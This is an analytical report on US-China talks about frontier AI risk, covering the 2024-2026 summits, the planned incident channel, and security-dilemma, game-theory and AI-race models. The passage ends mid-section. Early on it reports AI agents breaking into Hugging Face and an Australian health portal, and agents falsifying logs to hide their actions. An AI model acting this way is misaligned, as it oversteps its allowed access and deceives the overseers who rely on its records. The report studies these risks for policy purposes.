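# What obstructs US-China cooperation on frontier AI safety, and whether the rivals' self-descriptions matter

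## What have the United States and China agreed on AI so far?

The United States and China are the two leading producers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Since 2024 the two governments have held talks on the dangers of these systems. They have agreed to keep talking, to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents and, in very general terms, to keep people involved in certain military decisions, but they have not agreed to limit what either country builds.

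Some of the dangers cross borders, so neither government can deal with them just by regulating its own companies. Developers might lose control of a system and be unable to stop or correct it, or criminals or terrorists might misuse one. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has handled much of the diplomacy, named both uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups as possible topics for the talks, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

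AI agents are programs that carry out long tasks, often on the internet, without a person approving each step, and they can do unintended damage. During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They also falsified logs to hide their actions, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, which cited Reuters. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Australia is an American ally, but if the portal had been Chinese, Beijing might have taken the intrusion for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an intrusion was not an attack.

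Agreements about such risks differ in how much they require of governments. A **contact agreement** commits the two sides to talk, or to notify each other of incidents, but does not limit what either may build. It requires officials' time and some candour. A **common-practice agreement** sets shared tests, standards or declared rules of conduct, without intrusive checking. For example, both governments might have their laboratories run the same test for bioweapons knowledge before releasing a model, each taking the other's word that the test was done. A **verified limit** is an agreed restriction on developing or using AI, where each side can check that the other complies. An example is a cap on the computing power used to train any one model, with foreign inspectors in the data centres.

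Actual promises don't always fit neatly into one category. If the other side can't check a pledge to keep AI out of some decision, the pledge is a declared rule of conduct and belongs under common practice, even though it restricts the use of AI and sounds like a limit.

The argument over why the two governments have agreed so little also requires distinguishing a state's self-description from its identity. A state's *self-description* is what it publicly says it is, stands for and opposes. Donald Trump told a gathering of leaders in November 2026 that his country was "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence" (his preferred word for AI), while Xi Jinping in July called for a "symphony of international cooperation" in place of one country's solo performance, as The Daily Jagran (2026), an Indian newspaper, reported. *State identity* is the shared understanding of what a state is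 that guides its conduct. Self-descriptions are imperfect evidence of identity because a government can change its language for a week without changing its policy. Trump called Xi "my friend" in Shenzhen that November, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Three days earlier, his Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips.

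### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first official US-China talks devoted to AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed to hold them the previous November, at a summit in Woodside, California. American officials from the National Security Council and the State Department met a delegation led by China's foreign ministry. In separate statements afterwards, the Americans said they had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The governments issued no joint statement and set no date for another round, and no second round took place before Biden left office.

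Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The nuclear statement is a common-practice agreement, meaning a declared rule with no provision for checking compliance. It remains the most specific statement about AI that leaders of the two countries have put in writing together.

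The Lima statement probably required nothing new of the United States. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was valuable because China said so as well. Neither leader defined "human control", and the phrase is broad enough to include a president who formally makes the decision but has four minutes to do so and relies entirely on software for a picture of the incoming attack. The Lima wording covers the decision to launch but does not mention the warning systems and analysis that lead up to it.

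### Beijing, May 2026

Trump and Xi held their first summit of 2026 in Beijing in mid-May. The White House's account of the results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), contains nothing on AI. It lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, two new bodies to manage trade and investment, and the reopening of China's market to American beef.

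On the Tuesday after the visit, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the leaders had had "constructive exchanges" on AI, and South China Morning Post (2026) reported that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance. On this evidence, the May visit produced a promise of talks, which China announced and the American fact sheet omitted. The omission does not necessarily mean that Washington disputed the promise. The fact sheet seems intended to promote the visit's achievements, and a future meeting about AI risk is less suited to that purpose than an aircraft deal.

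The two accounts also differed in other ways. Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, found that Washington presented a set of deals while Beijing presented a doctrine, and that the two governments meant different things by "strategic stability". Specialists in DigiChina's Stanford University forum, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, were unsure what the new consultation channels would achieve. Two months later the dialogue was still only a plan; Asia Times (2026) dates the first Reuters report of it to 21 July.

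### Washington, September 2026

The plan became an agreement during Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. In preparatory talks just before the visit, Chinese and American teams discussed AI alongside trade, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent used those talks to push for an incident channel.

This time both governments announced that they had established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, would hold the next exchange by November, and would set up a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The White House wording in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and the Chinese wording in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) match almost clause for clause, except that the Americans call the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the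 Chinese call it the AI Dialogue. In Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi added that the leaders had also agreed to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, but he did not say how.

These agreements only provide for contact between the two governments. The published terms don't require either government to test, delay or refrain from building a model, and Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The analysts it cited saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups might keep disputes from escalating.

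Observers disagree about why Washington wanted the talks. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators attributed the American interest to fear that China was gaining the upper hand. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead "gives him more leeway" to approve discussions. Both claims are hard to test from outside the government, and some American officials could easily be worried while others are confident.

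### The incident channel

The channel is the most practical result of the talks, but the published terms leave most of its details unspecified. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would warrant using it or what notice each side would give. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked in comments to AFP whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line.

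Specialists interviewed by VOA described what they expect the United States and China would need to notify each other of AI incidents, though no government has adopted these measures. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents, so that officials would know about them. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough for one to notify the other. Each would probably also need technical staff, who could work in an existing AI safety institute or a new regulatory body.

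Experts' examples imply different thresholds for when one government would warn the other about an AI incident. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave damage to people or to an economy, such as an unintended AI cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. A breach like the one in Australia would clearly meet Triolo's threshold but might well fall short of Chan's. A low threshold would bring more warnings, and earlier ones, but would oblige each government to tell its rival about many embarrassing incidents at its own companies. With a high threshold, the governments would not use the line until something had already gone badly wrong.

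Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. A government whose company had lost track of its AI agents would have strong reason to say so quickly, before the other side drew its own conclusions, but a government that had ordered an attack could send the same message. The recipient would know this, so a phone line alone doesn't settle LaRoche's question. The caller would need to back the warning with evidence the other side could examine, such as technical logs, which may reveal how a company's systems work. Triolo made a related point, that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Sisson thought communication should quickly reach both leaders if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

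On 10 November, more than six weeks after the summit, Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Speaking in New York ahead of the next Trump-Xi meeting, he raised expectations a little. He said the dialogue would include an exchange of "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Reuters reporting carried in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would have been only a step towards common practice, because two governments can describe their tests to each other without agreeing to run the same ones.

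Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Their agreement on AI is known mainly from an interview Bessent gave CNBC the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he said the leaders agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".

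If Bessent's account is right, this is a common-practice agreement, and it is broader than the Lima sentence on human control, which covered only nuclear weapons. But there is much less evidence for it, since no written statement after the talks contains it, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a passage from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi tells Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". The passage is compatible with Bessent's account, but it does not mention military decisions, and it reports what Xi proposed, not what the two men agreed.

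The wording is also inconsistent. Bessent referred to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions" in one sentence, and these are different rules. A drone that picks its own target would break the first rule, but it would break the second only if the strike counted as major, and nobody has said what counts. Later in the interview Bessent settled on the narrower version, that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. Probably no military would want to do that anyway. "Involved" is also loose, since it covers an officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries, and that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

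At the same gathering Trump ruled out anything more ambitious. He told the leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" and will not let anyone control or stifle the technology, The Daily Jagran reported, though he said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. The speech is consistent with a line of communication with Beijing and a sentence about human involvement, but it is very hard to reconcile with a verified limit, which by definition controls AI. Bessent took a similar position in his interview. He said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the understanding on military decisions had nothing to do with that competition.

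### Did the dialogue meet, and what is left for Miami?

The September agreement promised an exchange by November, and whether one took place depends on what counts as an exchange. The Korea Times took "next exchange" to mean the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen. If that is correct, the commitment was met by an hour's conversation that also covered farm exports, Iran and the Strait of Hormuz. If the agreement meant a session of officials and technical experts working through an agenda, there is no good evidence that one has taken place. Neither the Reuters report nor VOA's account of Shenzhen mentions such a session, or says whether the exchange of testing practices that Bessent had forecast went ahead. This is only weak evidence that no session took place, since officials can meet quietly. Still, an AI session might have been announced if there had been one, because on the day of the summit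 China's Commerce Ministry announced that the Board of Trade created in May had held its first meeting by video on 13 November.

Trump and Xi should meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has told Fox News that Xi will attend, according to the Russian news report *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (aif.ru, 2026). The unfinished business that Reuters lists for the summit is commercial: cuts in import duties and the fate of a tariff truce that expires on 10 January 2027. Patrick (2026) reported in July, in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, that Washington had cut back the G20's own agenda, which should at least leave the two leaders time to talk.

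Experts have low expectations for the longer run. Chan called a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship will allow.

### Two explanations

McGuire's reason was that the United States leads, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. This is a version of the more familiar explanation for why the two countries have agreed on so little. Each government worries that if it holds back, the other will pull ahead, each has companies and officials who gain from pressing on, and neither can see well enough into the other's laboratories to know whether promises are being kept. The rival explanation is that each state partly understands what it is through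 its opposition to the other, so accepting a joint binding limit would unsettle its identity even if inspectors could check every data centre. Both explanations fit the record from Geneva to Shenzhen, because a phone line and an unwritten understanding about human involvement require little trust and no change in how either country sees itself. Better inspection and different incentives could be enough to get a verified limit if the familiar explanation is right, but if the identity explanation is right, the two governments could have both and still refuse.

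## Why might two states that both prefer restraint still race?

The United States and China might race on frontier AI even if each would prefer to hold back as long as the other did too. Cold War political theorists, writing about armies and missiles, explained how this can happen without either side being greedy or foolish.

In a **security dilemma**, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so both may end up worse off. The political scientist John Herz, who named the problem, argued in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950) that where groups live side by side with no authority above them, each has to worry that another will attack or dominate it. Each gathers power to protect itself, which makes the others less secure and leads them to prepare for the worst too. This can start even if nobody wants conquest.

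The historian Herbert Butterfield came to much the same view by studying how wars look in retrospect. In his 1950 lecture *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, he observed that people in the middle of a fight see only the enemy's sins. Long afterwards, historians often find that each side was half right, one too wilful and the other too proud, and that a "terrible predicament" had set them against each other. Butterfield assumed ordinary greed and wilfulness on both sides, and thought that was enough to produce a terrible conflict.

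In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis brought the idea closer to a theory by asking what makes the problem milder or more severe. One of his examples is the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also raid any rival's coast and cut off its trade, whatever Britain intended. When Germany began building a powerful navy before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thought the British were only half right, because they overlooked what the Germans knew, that the British fleet could threaten German colonies and trade in any quarrel.

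Scott Bessent said in November that American laboratories must keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He may well have meant this defensively, but a Chinese official could still reasonably hear it as a threat.

### The stag hunt, in numbers

Jervis took his simplest illustration from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. All of them prefer the stag, but each will stay only if he expects the others to stay. Game theorists call this a **stag hunt**.

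Suppose two states developing AI each value mutual restraint at 4, racing while the other restrains at 3, a mutual race at 2, and restraint while the other races at 0. If p is the probability that the other state restrains, the average value of restraint is 4p, and the average value of racing is 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint has the higher average value only if p is above 2/3.

A government that puts the chance at 60 per cent should therefore race, even though it prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome. The other government is making the same calculation, and might be entirely peaceable and still race because it doubts that the first will hold back. Talking about these doubts can make matters worse, because a hunter who says he suspects the others gives them a reason to suspect him.

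Small changes in the payoffs make a large difference:

| Outcome for one state | Stag hunt | Stag hunt with a milder worst case | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It races, the other restrains | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| It restrains, the other races | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Restraint pays if p is above | 2/3 | 1/2 | never |

In the middle column, restraint is worth 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, which beats 2 + p once p passes 1/2. The other state is no more trustworthy than before, but being let down does less harm, so less trust is enough. Jervis thought that fear of exploitation drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else, and that states that can survive being cheated can wait and see. American officials had this argument about the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country had enough margin to survive a Soviet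 lead, while supporters thought that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". In AI, the argument is about how much time a country that fell behind would have to catch up.

Inspection helps because a state that would learn within weeks that its rival had cheated could start racing again before it had lost much. The two sides can also split one large bargain into a series of small ones, so that a single breach does little harm. Neither method removes the worry that a rival that is sincere today will change its mind, because leaders can't bind their successors.

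The right-hand column is a **prisoner's dilemma**. Racing alone is now worth 5, so racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Restraint does better only if 4p exceeds 2 + 3p, which requires p to be above 2, impossible for a probability. More trust shrinks the advantage of racing from 2 points to 1, but even a government certain of the other's restraint gets 5 by racing and only 4 by holding back.

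Which column describes the United States and China depends largely on what each thinks it would gain from being the only one ahead. A government that expects a decisive and lasting advantage would rate racing alone at 5. One that expects the winner to be unable to control its system might rate it at 3 or lower. Models of AI races cover this possibility in detail.

Two states can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma if they play it repeatedly. If each restrains itself until the other breaches, and then races forever, a state that cheats gets 5 once and then 2 in every later round, instead of 4 in every round. If d is the chance that each round leads to another, restraint is worth 4/(1 − d) and cheating is worth 5 + 2d/(1 − d), so restraint does at least as well whenever d is 1/3 or more. This condition is not demanding, but the argument assumes that a breach does not itself prevent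 a next round. If one state could use its lead in AI to end the competition for good, the other could not punish it.

More fear of AI wouldn't necessarily help either. Suppose officials come to believe that a mutual race would probably end in disaster, so its value falls to −1, while the value of being the only one to race stays at 5. A state that is sure its rival will race now does better to hold back and get 0. Each side therefore has a reason to appear committed to racing, so that the other holds back. Game theorists call this Chicken, and the danger is that both sides will try to appear committed.

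All this assumes that officials consider mutual restraint. A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis quotes, concluded in favour of building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It discussed what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia did, or if both did, but did not mention the possibility that neither would.

### Offence, defence and four possible worlds

The payoffs depend partly on technology. One of the two variables Jervis identified is whether offence or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. When defence has the advantage, a state can offset a rival's build-up with a smaller one of its own. Each response is smaller than the last, so the build-up dies out.

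The other variable is whether anyone can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. If they look different, a peaceful state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours, and an aggressor gives itself away by what it buys. Together the two variables produce four worlds:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive preparations look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm as aggressors do, and striking first may be the best protection | A security dilemma remains, but both states can often be secure enough |
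| **They look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; preparations for attack give warning | Doubly stable |

Most periods of history come closest to the top right. Fortifications usually favour the defender, but the armies that support them can also march forward. Europe before 1914 resembled the top left, because leaders acted on the belief that a fast attack would win quickly and with few losses. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis thinks that the powers could have been in the doubly stable world if they had understood the weapons they already had.

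With nuclear weapons, the usual meanings of offence and defence are reversed. Neither superpower could protect its cities, so each relied on being able to hit back after an attack. A missile shield counts as offensive because its owner could attack without fearing retaliation. Missiles on submarines count as defensive because they survive a surprise attack and, at least in 1978, were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets. A state that learns how to find the other side's submarines becomes a threat.

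### Where does frontier AI fall?

Offensive and defensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in software can help the software's owner repair them or an intruder exploit them. A data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is running chatbots, drug research or cyberattacks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead. This puts frontier AI somewhere in the top row.

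It is harder to say whether advanced AI favours attack or defence. Rendall and colleagues collect warnings that it could favour attackers by helping them invent biological weapons, find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. By the logic of nuclear deterrence, such a defence is as threatening as the other capabilities. Reliable submarine hunting would also move nuclear forces out of Jervis's safest world, a change he considered unlikely when he wrote.

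The political scientist James Fearon argues that a threatened state could take countermeasures that even a superintelligent system would struggle to defeat. Others expect spying to erase any lead before the leading state could use it. There is no direct evidence to settle these arguments, because nobody has built such a system. Evidence does exist for cyberattacks, since AI agents have already broken into Hugging Face and, according to Australia, a government health portal. But successful break-ins don't show that offence has the overall advantage, because defenders can use similar agents to find and fix the same weaknesses.

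Governments probably can't tell whether attack or defence has the advantage, and some will probably act as if attack does. Mistaken beliefs about this did serious damage in 1914. Rendall and colleagues think that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states too quick to act in a crisis. They are less sure that anyone would start a war to stop a rival's AI programme, because policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless research would be an enormous risk.

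Uses of AI can also differ in whether they favour attack or defence. Jervis thought weapons could be compared by whether each is *more* useful for attack or for defence, although some diplomats at the disarmament conferences between the world wars had insisted that any weapon is offensive or defensive depending on which end of it you are looking at. A system that only screens orders for dangerous DNA leans towards defence. Several writers want developers to concentrate on such tools, though Rendall and colleagues think more research is needed to know whether this could shift the balance.

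The recent history of AI shows some sign of Herz's circle. According to Zeng's *ChatGPT as a security threat* (2025), ChatGPT's success made China anxious about losing ground, and China pressed on with its own technology. The Chinese company DeepSeek's success then alarmed the United States. This sequence fits a security dilemma but doesn't prove one, because companies in both countries had commercial reasons to build these products anyway. Zeng also found that China was alarmed partly about ideology and the security of the regime. It responded to that concern by regulating generative AI at home, which is hard to describe as a move in an arms race.

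### Richardson's arms-race equations

The stag hunt treats racing as a single choice. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and a Quaker, wanted to describe how a build-up develops over time. He used two equations:

dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = bx − ny + h

Here x and y are the two states' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are their rates of change. The coefficients a and b measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms, while m and n measure how strongly the cost of its own arms restrains it. The terms g and h, which Richardson called grievances, represent hostility or ambition that would lead a state to arm even if its rival had no arms.

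The build-up stops when both rates are zero, which happens at x = (ng + ah)/(mn − ab) and y = (mh + bg)/(mn − ab). The two states will settle there only if mn is greater than ab, that is, if the restraining effect of cost outweighs their reactions to each other.

If a = b = 1 and m = n = 2, then mn is 4, which is greater than ab at 1, so the build-up settles. With grievances of g = h = 3, each state ends up at (6 + 3)/3 = 3 units of arms. With no grievances, each ends up at 0. If only one state has a grievance, so that g = 3 and h = 0, it settles at 2 units and its rival settles at 1, arming only because the other state does.

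If the two states react more strongly to each other's arms, their arsenals no longer settle at a stable level. With a = b = 3, no grievances and everything else unchanged, ab is 9, which is more than mn. If each state starts with one unit of arms, fear of the other initially adds arms at a rate of 3 while cost removes them at a rate of 2, so both arsenals grow faster and faster. Jervis's variables help explain whether arsenals settle or keep growing. Where defence has the advantage, states can safely react weakly. Before 1914 leaders believed that offence had the advantage and reacted sharply to each other's budgets, and Jervis was not surprised that Richardson's theory fits that period well.

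In the stable case, grievances of 3 would take each state to 1.5 units of arms even if the two ignored each other completely (a = b = 0). Reacting to each other doubles that to 3. But if the grievances disappeared, the arms would too, because in this case fear only amplifies existing hostility. The equations don't explain where that hostility comes from. Whoever uses them picks the values of g and h, which could stand for a territorial dispute, a leader's ambition or a national identity built around having an enemy.

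Applying the equations to AI raises further problems. It isn't obvious what x should measure, since chips, spending and capability don't rise together. Cost may also restrain AI development less than it restrained battleship building, because a company can sell access to its AI model and use the income to build the next one.

### What makes reassurance believable?

If two states are in a stag hunt, each needs to convince the other that it wants restraint. Saying so is not enough, because a state that planned to take advantage of the other would say the same thing. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that a reassuring gesture builds trust only if a state bent on exploitation would lose too much by making it, while a sincere state could still accept the risk.

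The earlier payoffs can illustrate this more simply than Kydd's own models do. Suppose a state thinks its rival is equally likely to be a security seeker, with the stag hunt's payoffs, or an exploiter, with the prisoner's dilemma's payoffs. The one-half chance of facing a security seeker is below the 2/3 needed for restraint, so the state races and both sides get 2. Now suppose the rival offers a concession that, if believed, will lead the state to restrain. A security seeker would then restrain too and get 4, while an exploiter would race and get 5, each minus what it gave up in the concession.

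If the concession lowers either kind of rival's payoff by 1, the security seeker ends up with 3 and the exploiter with 4. Both are better than the 2 they would get without it, so both kinds would make the concession, and observers couldn't tell them apart. Increasing the loss equally for both wouldn't help, because it would take a loss above 3 to deter the exploiter, and the security seeker would drop out at anything above 2. The concession has to hurt the exploiter more. If it lowers the security seeker's payoff by 1 and the exploiter's by 4, the exploiter would end up with only 1, so only a security seeker would make the concession.

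As an example of such a concession, Jervis suggested that it might be in America's interest to give up some of its ability to hunt submarines to reassure the Soviet Union about its nuclear deterrent. That ability would be essential to a country planning a first strike. A country with no such plan would lose much less by giving some of it up, though it might still need it to protect its shipping in a long war.

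Most of what Washington and Beijing have offered each other on AI would fail this test. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons committed the United States to its existing policy. An incident channel is easy to set up, and a state trying to win a race would want one too, if only to prevent an accidental war. Rendall and colleagues propose sharing research on how to keep AI under control, partly to signal that a state wants to avoid a race. They compare this to the American decision to tell the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Sharing may well make everyone safer, but it is weak evidence of good intentions. As they point out, no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of a superintelligent system, so an exploiter would also have reason to share the research.

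Washington's decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions looks like a stronger signal. A government determined to win outright would presumably keep such chips from its rival. But the sales also make money for an American company, so Beijing can explain them without assuming goodwill.

The difficulty arises from the condition in the top row of Jervis's table, where offensive and defensive postures look alike. A concession is convincing when it gives up something that mainly an exploiter would want, and a general-purpose technology offers few such things to give up. Even a state with peaceful intentions that agreed to stop training larger models would also give up whatever those models might do for medicine or its economy.

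### What if the other side really is aggressive?

Some states do want to dominate others, and reassurance cannot resolve that conflict of aims. Realists, who see international politics mainly as a contest for power, have raised this objection from the start. In 1951 a reviewer in The Spectator's *Reviews of the Week* suggested that Butterfield carried Christian charity almost to excess, since the power of bad men is never negligible.

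In a 1976 book, Jervis contrasted two ways a policy can go wrong. In a *spiral*, a state arms against a rival that is only frightened, and makes it more frightened and hostile. In a *deterrence failure*, a state makes concessions to an aggressor, which concludes that it can safely take more. The remedy for either mistake makes the other worse. Britain's leaders in the 1930s had the spiral of 1914 in mind when they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. Jervis wrote that this policy "helped destroy Europe".

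His answer was that a state has to find out which kind of rival it faces, and that it sometimes has evidence. Building weapons that are useful mainly for attack, or arming far beyond what defence could require, can suggest that a rival is aggressive. In January 1939, Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain that German rearmament was defensive. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked what the extra weapons were for.

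States can badly misread each other's intentions because they underestimate how threatening they look. During the Senate's hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty was evidence of aggressive intent. Neither man allowed for the possibility that Moscow was afraid.

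The kind of evidence that Jervis recommended is scarce for AI. Rendall and colleagues observe that China, at least in public, is not obviously talking or behaving as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also do not yet see the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. This is only modest evidence against the idea that China is set on winning no matter what, because a cautious state and an ambitious one would build many of the same data centres, and an ambitious one would have good reason to keep quiet about its aims.

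A visible spiral does not show what started it. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* defines a spiral as any conflict that feeds on itself, and counts the security dilemma as one of three sources, each needing a different solution. Jervis himself came to doubt the most famous example. According to Gavin's *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, a later article by Jervis argued that the security dilemma had not caused the Cold War. If decades of Soviet-American arms racing could have had another cause, alarm over ChatGPT and DeepSeek is not enough to show that fear drives the United States and China.

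## What do models of an AI race say about cooperation?

The stag hunt gives a state two choices, to race or to hold back. Real developers can also race more or less recklessly, for example by testing a new system for two weeks instead of six months. Formal models of AI races assume each side can trade safety for speed, and they calculate how much safety each will give up. The best-known models include a number for how much each side minds losing to the other. They take that number as given, as Richardson's equations do with grievances, but they show how much the outcome depends on it.

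### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

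A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the **enmity** between them. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins as long as there is no disaster, while at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by D (the paper writes Δ). If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. It would then win, and its expected payoff would be about s − D. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s, because the leader's AI works with probability s and the follower values that success at 1 − e. The follower will therefore overtake if

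s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

So the leader can afford safety of D/e and no more. If D/e is 1 or above, it can take every precaution and still win. With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0% |

In every row, the follower has cut its safety just enough to cancel the lead. The model counts a tie as a win for the leader, but the leader would lose if it took any more care.

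The technology and the teams' abilities are the same in all three rows. Hostility changes the result because it lowers the value of coming second, so a team that is behind has less to lose and will take bigger risks to overtake. This holds whether or not the hostility comes from identity. A government could have a high e because it sees itself as the other's opposite, or because it has concluded that the other would use powerful AI against it.

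Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, make a similar distinction. Enmity can be high because two states are already rivals, or because the technology is so powerful that losing would badly damage a state's security. They presume that the United States would not have taken the same risks to beat Britain to the atomic bomb as it took to beat Germany. Even bitter rivals have little reason to take such risks over a new fighter jet, because coming second would do them little harm. An observer who saw two states racing recklessly could infer that enmity was high but couldn't tell which of the two reasons explained it.

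The two sources of enmity suggest different remedies. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a remedy that changes only the stakes. Competing companies agree in advance that the winner will donate a share of any enormous profits to good causes. Since the loser also values those causes to some extent, it has less to lose. If the winner donates a share t, and w measures how much a company dislikes the donations on the same scale as e, the effective enmity falls to e(1 − t)/(1 − tw). With e at 0.5, half the profits donated and w at 0.2, it falls to about 0.28. For a lead of 0.2, this reduces the risk of disaster from 60 to 28 per cent without any change in how the companies feel about each other.

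Applying this to states is harder because they have no court to enforce payment. Even where courts exist, Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with transformative AI might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and keep the money.

The model also assumes that each team's capability is fixed, that there is a single winner, and that precautions always slow a team down. But if customers or armies prefer reliable systems, some safety work may help a team compete. The paper excludes values of e above 1, which would describe a team that prefers a disaster to its rival's success. If some leaders feel that way, the model understates the danger.

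### Does it help to know how far along the rival is?

Inspectors who check compliance with an agreement would also learn how advanced each side is. Whether this improves safety depends on the kind of race.

Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations, drawing each team's capability at random between zero and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than risk-taking. Their formulas give these average risks for two teams:

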